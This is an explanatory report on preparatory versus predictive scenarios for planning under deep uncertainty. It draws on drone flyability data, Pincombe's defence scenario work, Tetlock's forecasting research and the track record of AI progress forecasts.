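# Preparatory and Predictive Scenarios: Testing the Robustness and Adaptability of Options under Deep Uncertainty

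## What preparatory and predictive scenarios are

Preparatory and predictive scenarios are two ways of using descriptions of the future to choose a plan, design or policy. With a predictive scenario, planners describe the future they expect and fit the plan to it. With preparatory scenarios, they identify the range of conditions that could matter, then check how each candidate plan performs across that range.

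A relief agency might need a small drone to carry medicine to villages cut off by a flood. It could buy one that flies well in the forecast conditions of mild temperatures, light wind and no rain. Or it could list the temperatures, winds and rainfall that might occur wherever the drone may have to work, and test every drone on the market against them all. The drone chosen from the forecast will probably be cheaper and will do the job if the forecast holds, but it will be grounded if a storm sits over the valley for three days.

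Real drones differ by about this much. *Weather constraints on global drone flyability* (Gao, Hugenholtz and colleagues, 2021) simulated how often drones could fly by comparing ten years of hourly weather data with manufacturers' published limits. A common commercial drone, which tolerates 0 to 40 °C, wind up to 10 metres per second and no rain, could fly a global median of 23.6% of the time, or 5.7 hours a day. A weather-resistant delivery drone, rated for −20 to 46 °C, wind up to 14 metres per second and 50 millimetres of rain an hour, could fly 85.0% of the time. Location matters a great deal for the common drone, which could fly 94.8% of the time in Alexandria but 29.8% in Singapore. An agency that planned for Alexandria would lose little by buying it, but if the agency had to work in Singapore instead, the drone would be grounded more than two-thirds of the time.

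### Options, scenarios and deep uncertainty

An option is the plan, design, policy or system being assessed. Here the options are the drones. A scenario is a description of conditions that an option may have to face. It can be a forecast, though some definitions exclude forecasts. EFRAG, which drafts the European Union's sustainability reporting standards, defines a scenario as a plausible description of how the future may develop and adds that scenarios are neither predictions nor forecasts. *Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson, Höjer and colleagues, 2006) counts predictive work as scenario work because many practitioners do, while acknowledging that early scenario writers such as Kahn and Wiener would have objected. This report uses the broader definition because the narrower one would make "predictive scenario" a contradiction.

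Deep uncertainty is easiest to see against ordinary risk. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, uses roulette to show how standard decision theory sets up a choice. The options are the bets, and the possible states of the world are the slots where the ball can land. The theory tells the gambler to pick the bet with the highest expected utility:

expected utility of option i = p₁·u(cᵢ₁) + p₂·u(cᵢ₂) + … + pₘ·u(cᵢₘ)

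Here pⱼ is the probability of state j, cᵢⱼ is the result if the gambler chooses option i and state j occurs, and u is how much the gambler values that result. On a fair wheel with 37 slots, every p is 1/37. This is risk with known probabilities, because the gambler doesn't know where the ball will stop but knows everything needed to calculate the sum.

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study for the RAND Corporation, gave the definition of deep uncertainty that most later writers start from. It is a condition in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of three things: the right models of how the driving forces relate, the probability distributions for the key variables, and the value of the possible outcomes. Without an agreed model, the formula has no reliable consequences c; without probabilities, it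 has no p; and where people want different things, it has no shared u. Often each party can still calculate an answer, but the answers differ and the mathematics cannot settle which is right.

Only part of the drone problem is deeply uncertain in this sense. The weather in a known city is fairly close to roulette, because ten years of records give usable frequencies. But the agency does not know which disaster will come next, or in which country and season. Its doctors and accountants may also disagree about how many aircraft it is worth losing to get one batch of insulin through.

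A critical uncertainty is a factor whose future value is unknown and affects which option does well. Gao and colleagues found that, in the world's 100 most populated cities, tolerating more rain and wind greatly increased flying time, while tolerating more extreme temperatures increased it little, because 65 of those cities lie in tropical or temperate climates. Temperature is therefore uncertain but hardly critical for an agency that serves only tropical or temperate cities, though near the poles it would be one of the first factors to consider.

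### Pincombe's comparison

The contrast between preparatory and predictive scenarios comes from *Scenarios for Trusted Autonomous Systems*, a 2016 talk by Brandon Pincombe, then an analyst at Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. Most of the claims in his slides are only a line or two long. The supporting arguments are in the works he cites, including a 2012 paper he co-wrote on eliciting critical variables from busy experts and a 2014 paper by Derbyshire and Wright on scenario methods that leave out causation.

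The predictive approach uses one scenario for each situation that planners must deal with. Pincombe adds that this may take many scenarios, so the number of scenarios does not distinguish the two approaches. If a defence ministry has thirty predictive scenarios, each describes a war that it expects and has a plan for. In the preparatory approach, the scenarios cover the critical uncertainties, which Pincombe also calls the dimensions. An analyst adds a scenario because it covers a combination of conditions that the others don't, whether or not anyone expects that combination to occur.

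He also writes that in predictive work "solutions are predicted futures". The phrase is unclear, but it most likely means that the plan has the forecast built in, so accepting one means accepting the other.

Predictive plans are brittle. They do well in the expected conditions and fail when conditions differ, and Pincombe notes that enemies have a motive to make them differ. Preparatory work can fail too, if the analyst chooses the wrong dimensions and so tests every option thoroughly against things that do not matter. Pincombe's example of preparatory work succeeding is the oil company Shell, whose scenarios before the 1970s oil shock did not predict an embargo but did prepare the firm for a medium-term squeeze on supply. One company's story can't show that the method works in general, but it does show that a preparatory scenario can succeed without coming true in its particulars.

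Once the dimensions are known, they can serve as the axes of a scenario space, which contains every combination of values along them. Pincombe allows analysts either to write up points or regions in this space as scenarios or to work with the dimensions directly. One reason to consider the second approach is a criticism by Lempert and colleagues, who compare a single scenario to a one-legged stool, useful only as part of a set, and say that even the usual set of three or four is an arbitrary selection from a very complicated future. They propose having a computer generate hundreds to millions of cases instead.

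### Robust options and plastic options

Pincombe's rule for judging options is short: "Robust options deal with all scenarios; Plastic ones can adapt to all scenarios." Spelled out a little, a robust option performs acceptably across the scenario space as it stands. A plastic option may need changing, but its owners can change it in time and at a cost they can bear. ("Adaptable" means the same thing.)

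Pincombe borrows "plasticity" from biology, where it refers to an organism's capacity to adjust to changes in its environment, and he insists that it exists only within bounds. He illustrates the bounds with temperatures. In Tanunda, a town in South Australia, an average day in May runs from 6.9 to 17.5 °C, but the records for the month are −2.1 and 28.9 °C. The records for Australia as a whole are −23.0 and 50.7 °C, and his list also includes Venus, at 462 °C. The common drone, rated for 0 to 40 °C, can handle an average May day in Tanunda but not the coldest on record. The weather-resistant drone covers every May on record there but neither of Australia's extremes. An option is therefore robust only relative to a stated space of scenarios, and "all scenarios" means all those inside that space, which for a drone should not include Venus.

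A fleet illustrates plasticity better than a single aircraft. *Implementation of drone based delivery of medical supplies in North-East India* (Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial that delivered about 20,000 units of medical supplies in the states of Manipur and Nagaland. No one type of drone suited every route, so the team chose among them by load, landscape and weather. They flew small multirotor craft on a 6-kilometre hop, a single-rotor helicopter on a 32-kilometre route and a hybrid fixed-wing drone over 80 kilometres. The programme could adapt even though each aircraft had narrow limits. Adapting "in time and at bearable cost" was harder, because moving the drones between sites was difficult and several key components had to be imported under licence, which was slow and expensive.

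Lempert and colleagues use "robust" more broadly than Pincombe, who distinguishes robust options from plastic ones. They call a strategy robust if it performs reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of plausible futures and by the standards of people with different values. They add that such strategies are often adaptive. In their usage, adapting is therefore one way of being robust. Pincombe's usage separates whether an option works unchanged from whether it can be changed quickly enough, and these two questions need different tests.

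### Predictive, explorative and normative scenarios

Most of the literature on futures studies divides the field into three. Börjeson and colleagues sort scenarios by what the user needs to know: what will happen (predictive), what can happen (explorative), or how a specific target can be reached (normative). For the relief agency, next week's weather forecast is predictive, the range of weather it might face is explorative, and a study of what it would take to get medicine to every village within two hours is normative.

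Pincombe's predictive scenarios match the predictive class well, except that the class can also include preparatory work. Foresight4Food's *Scenarios*, a guide for people who work on food systems, puts both forecasts and what-if analyses in the predictive class. A what-if analysis changes something in the expected future. An analyst who runs enough of these, across the factors that matter, is doing preparatory work, even though the guide classes what-if analyses as predictive.

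Most preparatory scenarios are explorative, but explorative scenarios need not test anything. *Anticipatory Ethics and the Role of Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Diakopoulos and Hullman, 2020) proposes that computer scientists write explorative scenarios to think through the social consequences of a technology they have just built. Its running example is the use of deepfakes (synthetic audio or video of real people) in an election. Each scenario specifies values for dimensions such as who acts, with what motive and through which channel. Together, these dimensions define a scenario space, although the paper doesn't call it that. The scenarios are meant to identify ethical issues, and the paper has no set of options to test against them.

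The explorative class also differs in including developments that the decision makers can influence. In preparatory work, those developments belong to the option, and the scenario includes only the conditions the option has to cope with. If the agency can decide to keep spare batteries warm, for example, that decision is part of the option, while the weather is part of the scenario.

Neither of Pincombe's two scenario types corresponds to normative scenarios. Testing still involves a target, but it is the minimum acceptable performance, which someone has to define before the test.

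### The same story as forecast and as test point

Whether a scenario is predictive or preparatory depends on how it is used, not on its text. Take a scenario of ten days of drizzle with wind at 12 metres per second. If the agency treats it as a forecast, it buys the weather-resistant drone, and whether that was the right choice depends on whether those ten days arrive. If the agency treats it as a test point, it records that the common drone fails in these conditions and the weather-resistant one passes, then moves on to the next point.

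Being very unlikely is a serious objection to a forecast, which is supposed to be the likely outcome, but a weak objection to a scenario used as a test point. OTexts' *Scenario forecasting*, part of an online forecasting textbook, makes the same contrast and notes that each scenario may have a low probability. Lempert and colleagues describe the usual standard in scenario planning: some participants may think a scenario exceedingly unlikely, but none should be able to prove it impossible. A better objection to a test point is that it repeats another, or that every option does equally well there.

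Helgeson's account of climate planning illustrates both uses. In what he calls the top-down approach, planners predict a region's future climate in as much detail as they can, then devise options to suit it. The bottom-up approach starts with a particular option and a minimum standard it must meet. His example is a simplified study of the reservoirs that supply Boston. The option was to leave the system as it was, and the standard was a 95% chance of meeting demand in full in any given year. The analysts then worked backwards to find the combinations of temperature and rainfall at which the reservoirs would miss that standard. Planners using the top-down approach would design for a projection of a hotter, drier Boston, while those using the bottom-up approach would check whether it falls within the conditions they had already found would make the option fail.

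The second procedure can still use probabilities. Once the chart exists, somebody can ask the climate scientists how likely the failing region is. The scientists then judge two broad states, "too dry" and "wet enough", instead of producing a detailed forecast, and Helgeson thinks such a judgement will generally be more credible.

Preparatory scenarios still involve some prediction, because whoever sets the limits of the scenario space is deciding what could plausibly happen. Leaving out Venus, for example, is a prediction of sorts. But it takes far less knowledge to say that the wind at a site will stay below some speed than to say what the wind will be, and planners under deep uncertainty may know only enough to set the limit.

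The method as a whole has four steps, which analysts usually go through more than once:

1. **Find the dimensions.** Ask which factors are both unknown and able to change the choice of option, usually by surveying people with experience of the field.
2. **Lay out the space.** Set a range for each dimension, then pick points or regions within it, or use the whole of it.
3. **Test the options.** See where each one fails as it stands, and whether its owners could change it in time.
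4. **Look for what the dimensions left out.** Gao and colleagues had no data on icing, which most drone manuals do not mention and which causes crashes. In Manipur, air traffic controllers had the medical team suspend a drone operation because of an attack on an army convoy, and no list of weather conditions would have included that.

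## Why plans built on one predicted future are brittle

Walker complains in *Adapt or Perish* (2014) that most planners extrapolate a trend to one "most likely" future and optimise their plan for it, even when they know they face deep uncertainty. There are five main arguments that such plans are brittle, and each applies to only some plans.

### Many assumptions have to hold at once

A detailed prediction is correct only if all its assumptions are true. If it contains n independent assumptions, each with probability p of being true, the chance that they all hold is pⁿ. For ten assumptions, that chance is 35% if each is 90% likely, and 11% if each is 80% likely. So a planner can be fairly sure of each assumption in a forecast and still have to expect the forecast as a whole to be wrong. People are bad at judging these combined probabilities. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (Pilditch,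 2024) lists errors about conjunctions among the standard failures that psychologists find in reasoning with probabilities.

If a plan depends on ten independent assumptions, each 90% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is about 35%. But assumptions are rarely independent. If they tend to be true together, the chance can be as high as 90%. If they tend to fail in different circumstances, it can fall to zero, because ten separate 10% chances of failure can add up to 100%.

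A plan can also work when some details of the forecast are wrong. The relief agency's choice of drone depends on how hard it rains, but not on which day the rain starts. If only three of the ten assumptions affect the plan, and each independently has a 90% chance of being right, all three will be right about 73% of the time. The calculation should therefore include only the assumptions that affect the plan.

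A single wrong estimate can ruin a forecast. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model forecast when AI would transform the economy by combining estimates of spending, computing prices and algorithmic progress (how quickly better methods reduce the computing needed). A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective which found that Cotra came close on spending and prices, but that algorithmic progress was about 200% a year rather than the 30% she had estimated. Over five years, 30% annual growth multiplies a quantity by 3.7 and 200% growth by 243, so this error alone would put a five-year projection out by a factor of about 65. A few smaller errors were in the same direction, so they didn't offset it. Cotra had said she was least sure of this estimate, but a planner who used only her final date would not have seen that.

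*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes in detail how AI might progress up to the end of 2027. Eli Lifland, one of its writers, acknowledges in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that vague statements are more likely to be true. But he says that working things out in detail produces specific hypotheses, which are useful even when a particular one is unlikely. That is a good reason to write a detailed scenario, but it doesn't justify fitting a plan to one.

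### Fitting a plan removes its margins

Suppose the agency has to buy enough capacity to deliver d kilograms of medicine a day, and every kilogram of capacity costs money. If it plans for a single forecast, d̂, it minimises the cost of capacity x subject to x ≥ d̂, and the cheapest answer is x = d̂. If d̂ is the median forecast, demand will exceed capacity half the time. This happens even if nobody makes a mistake, because spare capacity has no value in the one future under consideration and the optimisation removes it.

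In practice, engineers add a safety margin, but they can't tell from a single forecast how big it should be. To decide that, they need to know how wrong the forecast might be, which already means planning for more than one future.

Walker warns that the performance of an optimised plan can deteriorate very quickly after small deviations from the expected future. This is true of plans that fail abruptly past a threshold. For example, a drone rated for wind up to 10 metres per second is grounded at 11. With many other choices, performance declines gradually. If the agency picks a cruising speed for a light headwind and the headwind is slightly stronger, the drone uses a little more battery than necessary. Near a smooth optimum, the loss grows roughly with the square of the forecast error, so small errors have almost no effect. It therefore helps to ask whether a plan fails gradually or all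 at once before worrying about the forecast.

Fitting a plan to one forecast can also remove margins that seem irrelevant under that forecast. Bowden, Pincombe and Williams, in *Feasible Scenario Spaces*, show this with an invented example about fire support, the artillery, aircraft and other weapons that assist troops on the ground. They compare a package that relies on the joint force, one that relies on two land-based systems, and one that relies on mortars and a loitering munition, a weapon that circles until it finds a target. They score each weapon from 0 to 1 on how well it operates far from the coast, copes with rough seas, fires safely near civilians, survives enemy counter-fire and keeps up fire for a long time.

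The expected future is a series of small dry-season raids on the thinly populated coast of northern Australia. Only sea state and endurance distinguish the packages in this future, since distance inland, civilians and counter-fire don't favour any of them. All three packages meet the requirements, but the joint package exceeds them four times, the mortar package three times and the land-based package twice. A planner would choose the joint package and rank the land-based one last.

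The war is then fought at least 500 kilometres inland instead of on the coast. The enemy operates among civilians and can fire back, and troops need support for long periods. No package meets every requirement, but the land-based one comes closest by a clear margin. The ranking changes because the comparison for the coastal raids gave no weight to distance, civilians or counter-fire, which all matter inland.

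The example shows that a careful comparison based on one future can rank the options wrongly for another. Bowden and colleagues made up the scores, so we can't tell from them how often rankings reverse in real procurement.

### Opponents respond to the plan

A forecast can stop being accurate once someone acts on it. Suppose smugglers can use a northern or a southern crossing, and records show that they go north 80% of the time. A border force with one patrol sends it north every night and expects to stop 80% of them. Once the smugglers notice, they all go south and the patrol stops nobody. If the border force had chosen the crossing each night by tossing a coin, it would have stopped about half of them whichever way they went.

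Military planners often face this problem. Bowden and colleagues point out that good surveillance stops an enemy from moving in open formation and pushes it into towns and difficult terrain. A force designed to fight that enemy in the open will then have to fight it there instead. They also describe how jungle confines wheeled vehicles to a few routes, so the enemy can easily predict where a force that relies on them will travel and lay mines there. The Indian Army learned this in Sri Lanka, according to a retired Indian general who corresponded with Bowden and colleagues.

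Darryn Reid, who was a principal scientist in the same Australian defence organisation as Pincombe, takes the argument much further in *Unpredictable Outcomes in Unstructured Environments*. He argues that prediction is in general paradoxical, because a prediction can become part of what it describes. He compares self-defeating prophecies with Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which implies that a consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency.

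The comparison proves less than Reid wants. Suppose that publishing a forecast of v% for a candidate changes her actual vote to f(v)%. If f is continuous, then f(v) = v for at least one v between 0 and 100, and a pollster who publishes that value will be right even though voters reacted to the forecast. Herbert Simon made this argument in 1954. The argument fails for the smugglers because they switch abruptly from one crossing to the other. The only stable forecast for them is 50% for each crossing, which is correct but useless for deciding where to send the patrol.

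This reason for brittleness applies only when someone can learn about the plan, wants it to fail and can act differently, so it does not apply to a storm.

Forecasters can also exclude people's response to a forecast by making the forecast conditional. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI would reach certain abilities if development went as fast as technically feasible. If governments read the forecast and slow development down, the forecast becomes much harder to score, though it isn't proved wrong. A planner still has to guess what governments will do.

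### Experts forecast distant events poorly

Pincombe's slides illustrate this point with famous failed predictions, including Thomas Watson of IBM's supposed estimate in 1943 that the world would need about five computers. There is no good evidence that he said it. The quote most likely comes from a 1953 shareholders' meeting, where his son, Thomas Watson Jr., said that IBM had expected five orders for a new machine from a sales tour and had come back with eighteen. Genuine examples wouldn't prove much either, because people collect them for being wrong.

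The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts before anyone knew which would fail. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he recruited 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. Over about two decades, they gave him some 82,000 probability estimates. A typical question had three possible answers, such as a country's growth rate staying about the same, rising or falling. The expert divided 100% among them, and Tetlock later compared these probabilities with what happened. If a forecaster is well calibrated, events given a 70% chance should occur about 70% of the time.

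As a group, the experts scored worse than if they had given each of the three possible answers a one-third probability. In their own fields, they did no better than well-read people from outside, and they were less accurate than crude statistical rules such as assuming that the recent trend would continue. Experts who explained most things with one big idea did worse than those who drew on many, and did especially badly on long-range questions in their own speciality.

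This is strong evidence against fitting a plan to one confident expert's view of world politics, but weaker evidence against prediction itself. The crude rules beat the experts because they captured some regularity in the world that the experts found reasons to dismiss. Some distant events are also easier to forecast than others. Tetlock and colleagues later scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead, and found that specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons but not which borders would move.

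Asking a single expert also hides disagreement. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, separated the uncertainty each expert expressed about AI from the disagreement among experts. The two each accounted for roughly half of the total variation in the forecasts. A planner who relies only on the error bars of one member of such a panel will miss about half of the uncertainty.

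### More data may not help

The usual remedy for a poor forecast is to collect more data, which often works. If the agency measures the wind on n independent days, its error in estimating the average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so taking four times as many measurements halves the error. This holds only if the process that produces the wind behaves in certain ways.

Bowden and colleagues name two conditions that together make a process ergodic. Stationarity means the average and spread of the process don't change over time, and regularity means any sample from it is representative of the whole. In an ergodic process, the average over one long history approaches the average over all the histories that could have happened.

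A process can be stationary without being ergodic. Suppose headquarters tosses a coin to post the agency permanently to either Alexandria or Singapore. The common drone's flying time is 94.8% in Alexandria and 29.8% in Singapore, which averages 62.3% over the two possible histories. The agency's records will never settle at that average, because it will work in only one of the cities. In Alexandria they will settle at 94.8%, and another fifty years of them will add nothing about Singapore.

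Changing conditions cause a different problem, because old data become misleading. Suppose the average demand for medicine rises by 1 unit a year, random variation around it has a standard deviation of 10 units, and the agency estimates this year's average by taking the mean of the last n years. The expected squared error is

σ²/n + δ²(n − 1)²/4

where σ is the random variation and δ the annual rise. The noise shrinks as n grows, but the mean falls further behind. With σ = 10 and δ = 1, the best choice is about six years of data, which gives a typical error of 4.8 units. Thirty years of data give an error of 14.6, which is worse than the 10 the agency would get by looking at this year alone.

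An analyst who recognises a trend can correct for it and use the older data again. Change undermines prediction when it follows no rule that the analyst knows, or when the rule also changes.

In his version of this argument, Reid correctly says that a fully deterministic system can be unpredictable, because tiny differences in its starting state grow into large ones. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting state ten times more accurately adds only 3.3 days of useful forecast. This explains why prediction can be good over a short range and hopeless over a long one. But he gives Bernoulli systems and K-systems as examples of processes that are not ergodic, and in standard mathematics both are ergodic. Repeated spins of a roulette wheel, for example, form a Bernoulli system. Nobody can predict the next spin, but a long record reveals the odds. His examples show that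 individual events can be unpredictable, but they don't show that more data give no information.

His underlying worry still holds after the correction. Data are informative only under strict conditions, and he thinks most projects to build autonomous systems assume those conditions are met. Bowden and colleagues say that future security threats are non-ergodic. They don't test this, but it's plausible for wars, which are few and are fought with changing weapons by people who have studied the previous war.

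They also borrow an argument from Reid and his colleague Jason Scholz that any finite body of evidence fits infinitely many rules. The sequence 2, 4, 6 fits the rule 2n, but it also fits 2n + c(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3) for every value of c, so the next term could be any number. This argument alone can't explain why the state of the world in 2060 is harder to predict than tomorrow's sunrise, because it applies equally to both. The difference is how often people have tested the relevant rule in conditions like the ones ahead.

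Giffin and Reid had attacked the same habit of thought in a 2003 paper, *A Woven Web of Guesses, Canto Two*, which Pincombe cites. The paper criticises network-centric warfare, the doctrine that linking sensors, commanders and weapons gives an army a decisive advantage in information. The "myth of inductivism" in its subtitle is the belief that accumulating observations leads to the truth. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, Giffin and Reid treat knowledge as guesses that survive attempts to refute them. A planner who applies this idea looks for evidence that the forecast is failing instead of collecting more cases that agree with it. This is good advice even for someone who thinks, as most statisticians do, that well-chosen data can support a forecast as well as refute it.

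### What forecasters do well

Tetlock's later work is some of the best evidence in favour of prediction. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, ran a tournament in which teams gave probabilities for hundreds of questions about world events, most of which had answers within about a year. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team. Each year they named the top 2% of their volunteers superforecasters, and most of these kept performing well the following year, which luck alone would not produce.

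Forecasting tournaments depend on a scoring rule, usually the Brier score. This is the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The rule penalizes overconfidence heavily. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 95% scores 0.9025, while a forecast of 60% scores 0.36.

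The current equivalent is ForecastBench, which Epoch AI, a research group, describes as an ongoing test of AI systems against human forecasters on questions not yet resolved. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, reported that AI models had matched superforecasters. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) disputes how much this result means for questions taken from prediction markets, where forecasters are given the market price. Of the 527 human and AI forecasters tested by 11 August, none beat that price after a correction for the number of tests. If this analysis is right, a planner who can look up a market price would gain little by hiring a forecaster to improve on it.

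Most of this evidence concerns the near future. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* notes that only a fraction of the questions have been resolved and that those skew towards the shortest horizons. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the comparison with AI, but the same limitation applies equally to the evidence for its superforecasters. A good record on questions that close within months is weak evidence that someone can forecast the conditions a warship will face in 2055.

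### AI forecasts as a test

Forecasts of AI progress are a useful test of this argument because they are detailed and disputed, and some of the dates they predicted are starting to arrive. The *AI 2027* team drew encouragement from a good early record. Its lead writer, Daniel Kokotajlo, published *What 2026 Looks Like* in 2021, and *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by another member of the team, judges that he got most of it right. His errors included expecting US restrictions on chip exports to China in mid-2024 (they came in late 2022) and a rise in AI-generated propaganda that didn't happen.

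Lifland (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, scored the newer scenario in February 2026. For each quantity he estimated how fast the world was moving compared with the scenario, so that 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. Overall, he put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. The components varied a lot:

| Quantity | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
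| Leading company's annualised revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Date of its $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The 65% also depends on the method of averaging. Using the 15 individual predictions instead of the categories gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland prefers the lower figure because seven of the 15 are about computing power, which he thinks says less about the pace of AI. His reason is sensible, but he is evaluating his own team's predictions, and the choice of method changes the result by as much as 19 percentage points.

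By August the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%, with 75% as a working figure. Part of the rise may be because it no longer counted the old mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the large miss on SWE-bench. It also acknowledged misses that a speed multiplier doesn't measure. In the scenario's "China Wakes Up" section, the Chinese government consolidates its AI companies by mid-2026, but the team saw no sign that this had happened.

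METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Zvi's late-2026 blog post *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes Kokotajlo and Lifland as saying that, if METR is right, AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Lifland moved his median date for an AI that could take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027. Kokotajlo had given such an acceleration only about a 4% chance.

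Other forecasters have missed in both directions. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected the best AI score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years early. A reader commented that the section had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and earlier models had solved three in total, so the jump was smaller than the percentages suggest. The experts' forecast was still too low, but 15 problems are too few to show precisely by how much.

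For 2025 as a whole, forecasts often erred in the other direction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* discusses a survey in which forecasters overestimated benchmark results. Lifland reports that respondents to a survey for that year expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by December, but the actual score was 81%. Yet they underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. A planner therefore can't correct these forecasts by always adding or subtracting a year.

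These forecasts can at least be corrected, because they came with numbers and dates. Vaguer predictions have to be made precise first. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research had to specify what Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" meant before putting its chance of coming true at around 6%. But correcting a forecast helps only with decisions that are still open. An organisation that had used Lifland's earlier median to start a four-year safety programme would have learned of his new date after spending the money. Zvi concludes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes that the crucial events come in 2027 and has no fallback if they don't.

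### When a prediction is good enough

Walker sorts uncertainty into levels and accepts forecasts for the milder ones. If planners are nearly certain, they can vary the inputs a little and see whether the answer changes. If statistics describe the uncertainty adequately, they can use a forecast with a confidence interval, or several forecasts with probabilities attached. He wants a different approach only when planners can list plausible futures but not their probabilities, or can't even list the futures.

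A forecast is good enough to plan on when people have checked the accuracy of the same kind of forecast over the same length of time, the process being forecast has not changed since, and nobody with a stake in the outcome will act differently after seeing the plan. A forecast of tomorrow's wind at a landing site meets these conditions, so the agency can use it to decide which aircraft to send up in the morning. No analyst, however good, can meet them when forecasting the country where the agency will be working in eight years.

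The consequences of being wrong also matter. Reid separates normal failure, which an organisation can absorb and recover from, from decisive failure, which ends the operation. A forecast that is right nine times in ten is excellent for choosing delivery routes if an error means a late parcel. If an error means losing the only aircraft with the only supply of antivenom, the agency should protect itself against that loss first, and Reid would have it bet on the other cases only what it can bear to lose. How likely the expected future must be to justify a cheaper option fitted to it depends on how much the option saves and how much harm its failure would do.

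Planners can also change the decision so that it depends less on prediction. Bowden and colleagues report that groups as different as climate scientists and oil field developers have responded to unknowable futures partly by turning long-term decisions into a series of short-term ones where possible. If the agency leases its drones one season at a time, it pays more per flight but only has to predict the coming season correctly.

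## Finding the critical uncertainties and laying out the scenario space

The relief agency could list hundreds of things it doesn't know about the next flood, from the strength of the wind to the mood of the local mayor. It can't test every drone against every combination of these unknowns, so it has to choose a few unknowns to focus on.

### What makes an uncertainty critical

Scenario planners commonly rank factors by uncertainty and importance, a step that the Dutch public health institute RIVM includes in its guidance. If the agency knows that every landing site will be at sea level, for example, it has no reason to test drones at altitude. Importance is harder to judge than uncertainty, because a factor can greatly affect the outcome without affecting which option the agency should choose.

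Suppose the same money buys either ten common drones or five weather-resistant ones, and that both types carry the same load. The weather-resistant drones can fly 85% of the time in any location, so on average 4.25 of the five can fly. Of the ten common drones, an average of 9.5 can fly in Alexandria but only 3.0 in Singapore. The weather-resistant fleet is better wherever common drones can fly less than 42.5% of the time, so location is a critical uncertainty. Packaging weight is not critical, because doubling it would greatly reduce the medicine each fleet delivers without changing which fleet delivers more.

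Location is critical only because of the drones' prices. If a weather-resistant drone cost five times as much as a common one, the budget would buy two of them, and the common fleet would be the better choice in both cities. Analysts therefore can't use one list of critical uncertainties for every decision. They need at least a rough idea of the options before they draw up the list, and they should review it when somebody proposes a new option.

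The highest-ranked option can still fail to meet a minimum standard. In Singapore, the ten common drones beat the two weather-resistant ones, but they are not enough if the agency needs four drones able to fly at any time. So a factor is also critical if it can change whether an option meets the minimum standard. Let V(i, z, w) be the performance of option i when the factor has value z and everything else has value w. The factor is critical if, for some plausible w, changing z changes which option has the highest V or which options reach the minimum.

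The words "for some plausible w" matter because factors that are harmless separately can be harmful in combination. Suppose a drone can fly 50 km on a full battery in easy conditions, and cold weather, a strong headwind and a heavy load each reduce its range by 8 km. On a 28 km route, it can cope with any two of these because it still has a range of 34 km, but all three reduce its range to 26 km and it lands short of the village. An analyst who started from easy conditions and changed one factor at a time would cross all three off the list.

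### Asking busy experts

People who have run operations are an obvious source of candidate factors, but they are usually short of time and posted to different places. Pincombe, Blunden and colleagues (2013), in *Ascertaining a hierarchy of dimensions from time-poor experts*, designed an online survey for such people and used it to find the factors that could shape future deployments of the Australian Army. (This is the paper that Pincombe's slides cite as 2012. The journal issue is dated 2013.)

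The survey is a variant of Delphi, a technique associated with the RAND Corporation, where Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer wrote in 1951 about using experts to estimate bombing requirements. In a Delphi exercise, experts answer questions separately and anonymously. The organisers send a summary of the answers and revised questions back to the experts, who can then change their answers. Pincombe says that the questions start out open and qualitative and become more quantitative, and that reaching consensus usually takes at least three surveys. His team mainly wanted a list of factors rather than a numerical estimate, which may be why he calls the team's process "Delphi-like".

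The team first chose a panel, which had 69 experts in the published study. In his slides, Pincombe writes that the team asked 93 experienced military experts from all corps of the Army and 25 students from the staff college. He doesn't explain why the numbers of experts differ. If 93 were invited and 69 took part, about three-quarters accepted, which would be a very good response. Alternatively, the team may have surveyed more people after finishing the paper.

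The experts then contributed their ideas online and anonymously, from any location and at any time. Anonymity matters in an army, where a captain may not want to dismiss a factor that a brigadier considers important.

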